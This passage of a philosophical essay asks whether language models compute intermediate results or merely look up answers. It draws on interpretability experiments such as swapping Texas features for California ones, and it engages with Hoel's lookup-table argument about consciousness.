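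With 1,000 tokens, the lists contain about 87 million numbers, counting them once after each layer. A look-up tree has one active node that stands for the whole history and already contains the reply. In the network, each unit responds to many different texts, and later layers compute on what earlier layers have added. Later tokens cannot affect the lists for earlier ones, so a computer can save its work on the earlier tokens instead of repeating it. The record of the conversation can therefore include this saved work as well as the words.

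But we need to know what information some of the numbers carry and what happens when someone changes them, because counting interacting numbers is no better a test here than it was for the addition chip.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised it from a similar sentence in its training data.

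Single neurons in language models are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a replacement model, which approximates parts of the original with 30 million *features*. A feature is inactive most of the time and often responds to one recognisable topic. They traced how the features affected one another as the replacement model completed the sentence, removed those that made little difference and grouped the rest by meaning. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and a group that promoted naming a capital then both promoted "Austin".

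This gave the researchers a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing its activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the ones for naming a capital hardly changed. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" instead weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features nearly unchanged.

They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. In the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They could also swap in features for places that were not US states, though this took a stronger intervention.

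The method's replacement model only approximates the original, and it reuses the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successes. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. So the swap shows that the Texas features help produce the answer, but not that they produce it alone.

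An engineer could also make a lookup table output "Sacramento" just by activating the row for the Oakland question while the machine was answering the one about Dallas. To rule out something similar in the network, we need to know whether the researchers changed the state from Texas to California or, in effect, just changed the city from Dallas to Oakland.

### Changing the state without changing the city

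Zahedi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-4B without a replacement model. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a technique from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to output that word at some later point. It can also reveal words that the model does not output. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

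Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with California by removing the Texas component from one token's list and adding four times as much in the direction for California. They did this for pairs of questions that the model answered correctly, using cities in the United States and elsewhere.

| What they replaced | Success, US cities | Success, other cities |
|---|---|---|
| The state or country, at the city's name | 92% | 98% |
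| The city, at the city's name | 65% | 85% |
| The state or country, at the last word | At most 8% | At most 22% |

A change succeeded if the model then gave the capital of the new state or country. Random changes never succeeded. Replacing the state succeeded more often than replacing the city, which suggests that the later layers were using the state.

The lens could also read "Texas" at the last word of the sentence, but replacing it there with "California" made the model output "California". The same word can therefore be readable in two parts of a model and play a different role in each, so observing the activations is not enough to determine its role.

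Adding four times the original amount might force the model to do something it would not normally do. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, avoided this in an experiment on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. He asked the model for the capital of the country where a given city is. For each of 1,038 cities, he identified the part of the activations at the city's name that represented the country, after removing what came directly from the name. He then replaced that part with the corresponding part from a question about a city in another country, without amplifying it.

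This changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of cases. Replacing all the activations at that token did so in 85%. Replacing only the part that represented the city's name had no effect, so the swap did not work by switching the model to another city. The question never named the country.

The effect also does not seem to depend on a few well-chosen sentences. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated search for features that represent the intermediate state or country in 100 questions of this kind. The search found such features for 97 of the questions. Strengthening those features made the right answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

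### The grain that these experiments support

The experiments support describing the network by its intermediate results. A description of the network's total state would not distinguish changing the representation of Texas from changing everything, and a list of all 87 million numbers would not show which of them represent Texas. The intermediate results also pass the same intervention test as the adding circuit's carry.

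These findings give less support to Chalmers's requirement that each component occupy its own region. The direction for Texas is spread across 2,560 numbers that also hold other information. Some results may be more localised. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that carried steps such as the one from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by steering them. But each step still depends on a set of neurons, which a description of one neuron at a time could miss.

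Another proposal was to require one physical change that has the same effect in every case. The Jacobian lens comes close to meeting this requirement for states and countries, because it fixes the direction for each word before anyone asks the questions. A look-up tree with arbitrarily numbered nodes has no such direction. But when Zahedi and colleagues asked for the opposite of a word or its French translation, swaps with the lens succeeded in at most 7% of cases. Copying the word's whole list from another question worked in 80–88%, so the information was there in some form. They suggest the lens fails because many ordinary words have several meanings, which are blurred by averaging over many texts. The requirement would therefore miss some states the network uses, just as it excluded the small network described by Geiger and colleagues.

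None of these experiments passes the hardest version of the revision test, which gives a name a meaning that isn't already in the table. The model already answers other questions with "Sacramento". The swaps show that the model uses a U.S. state as an intermediate step in naming a capital, but they don't show how it gets from the state to the capital.

Nobody can yet list all of a large model's intermediate results. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The defender of the criterion doesn't need a complete list to show that a network has intermediate results, but she can't say how much of the network's conversation depends on them.

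### Layers that work like memories

The step from Texas to Austin could itself be a lookup. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) argues that the part of each layer that works on one token at a time resembles a memory. If x is the token's list of numbers, the output of this part is

f(x · k1) v1 + f(x · k2) v2 + ...

The layer compares each *key*, k, with x. The better the match, the more of the corresponding *value*, v, the layer adds to the residual stream. The paper conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens likely to come next.

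*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes these layers as retrieving knowledge. It found the stored values nearly as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract with separate tools called sparse autoencoders.

If the view is right, a language model contains many small lookups, but it is still not a table of conversations. These layers typically have four times as many keys as there are numbers in a token's list. For lists of 2,560 numbers, that would be 10,240 keys in each layer and about 348,000 in 34 layers, far too few to match every history. Several keys can also match at once, and their values add up, as the entries did in Albus's CMAC. Later layers use the total.

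The network would therefore resemble the adding circuit built from small lookup tables, in which the carry appeared on the wires between them. Suppose a machine is given any of 1,000 cities and has to answer ten questions about the state that contains it. A single table of replies needs 10,000 entries. A table from cities to the 50 states, followed by a table of ten facts about each state, needs 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. The two-table machine still only looks things up, but it has an intermediate result, the state. Changing "Texas" to "California" between the two tables would change the answers to all ten questions about Dallas.

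Lindsey and colleagues found something like this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. The second group included what the researchers called a "lookup table" feature, which was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

The same feature was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature's result can also be a step in a longer calculation. For (4 + 5) × 3, the model used the 9 to reach 27. The feature therefore has a more varied role than any row in the addition chip.

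The replacement model may make computation look more like lookup than it is. In a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warned that such tools can "shatter" geometric structures. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. On the same task, the tools showed separate lookup features for different combinations of numbers. So whether a network seems to look up a sum or calculate it may depend on how someone divides up its activations. The granularity objection therefore applies here too, with the choice of grain built into the software. The change from 1995 to 1998 is harder to dismiss as an effect of the software, because it happened in the original model.

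### Memorised answers

Language models sometimes seem to reach an answer without an intermediate step. The joint review found direct paths from Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2, as well as paths through Texas. For cities outside the United States, Zahedi and colleagues found that the capital usually became readable at the last word no later than the country did, as one would expect if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city. Yet replacing the country at the city's name changed the answer in 98% of pairs. Either the model has both a direct route and one through the country, or the order in which words become readable is a poor guide to what the model uses.

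Shalev Merin's arithmetic tests provide stronger evidence. He gave Qwen2.5-7B problems such as b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b, and asked for the value of a without letting the model write out b first. If the model works out b and carries it forward, copying the later activations from a problem with a different b should change the answer to match. Using pairs of problems with the same final answer but different values of b, he replaced the activations at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. The answer changed as predicted in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when he replaced the activations at the original digits.

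He notes that this result fits a memorised lookup from the three digits in the problem. Three digits and two plus or minus signs give at most 4,000 problems, so memorising them would take little space. But the result also fits a calculation that happens all at once near the end, and other tests did not rule out a weak early trace of the answer.

The same model therefore has a clear intermediate result when it names a capital, but perhaps none when it does some two-step sums. The causal-interaction criterion has to apply to the states behind particular kinds of behaviour, as it did for a person whose cerebellum works like a lookup table.

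Some intermediate results may also be in the text that the model writes. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step, and checked whether the lens could read the correct answer before the reasoning began. The lens ranked the answer first for 92% of simple factual questions that the model got right, but for only 5% of puzzles about putting objects in order. For the puzzles, the model seems to have reached the answer while writing. If so, its earlier words were part of the causal chain, and the context did more than select a finished reply. The researchers did not test this by changing the words or the activations.

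### Hoel's chain of replacements

Hoel notes that a language model and a table can give the same replies, then describes an intermediate system, a network with a single layer of hidden units between input and output. By a mathematical theorem, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes if it has enough hidden units. If it were wide enough to have a separate hidden unit for every possible input, it would work just like a table.

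Hoel thinks a language model's replacements could be built by known methods, and that this might already be practical for a small enough model. A toy model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and a context of four would need a table of only 100 million rows. He finds it much less clear that anyone could define a table equivalent to a human brain.

Hoel argues that researchers can test a theory of consciousness only by comparing its predictions with evidence, and that for a language model the evidence is its behaviour. Suppose a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not. Replacing the model with the table changes the prediction but not the evidence, so Hoel counts the theory as falsified. If the theory implies that both are conscious, he thinks it must rest on behaviour alone and could never conflict with the evidence, which makes it trivial. He concludes that no informative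 theory can count today's deployed models as conscious. His argument doesn't rely on integrated information theory, under which they already score zero. He suggests that the dilemma doesn't apply to people because they learn continually.

This does not prove that language models do not think. An argument of the same form about thought would have to assume that behaviour is the only evidence of thought. A network and a table with the same replies do differ under the criterion, but Block invented his machine to show that such a difference is possible. The Texas experiment also provides evidence from inside the model. Continual learning is not obviously required for thought either, since a person who can no longer form lasting memories can still reason about what is in front of her.

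Hoel's description of the table also depends on the level of detail at which he describes it. He says that no information flows between its parts, and *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) treats a lookup as a single IF-THEN step. But information does flow between the parts of the addition chip. He could say instead that the table produces its reply without intermediate results. This would better describe a table of replies, but it would not cover a table of transitions.

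Hoel thinks the only important difference between the table and the network with one hidden layer is how far the network compresses the function. But narrowing the network also forces different inputs to share hidden units, so a unit can come to encode something those inputs have in common. Even then, no hidden unit can act on another. If a deep model gets from "nine" to "seven" by using one internal result to compute the next, a network with a single hidden layer can't carry out that sequence of steps, even if it gives the same replies.
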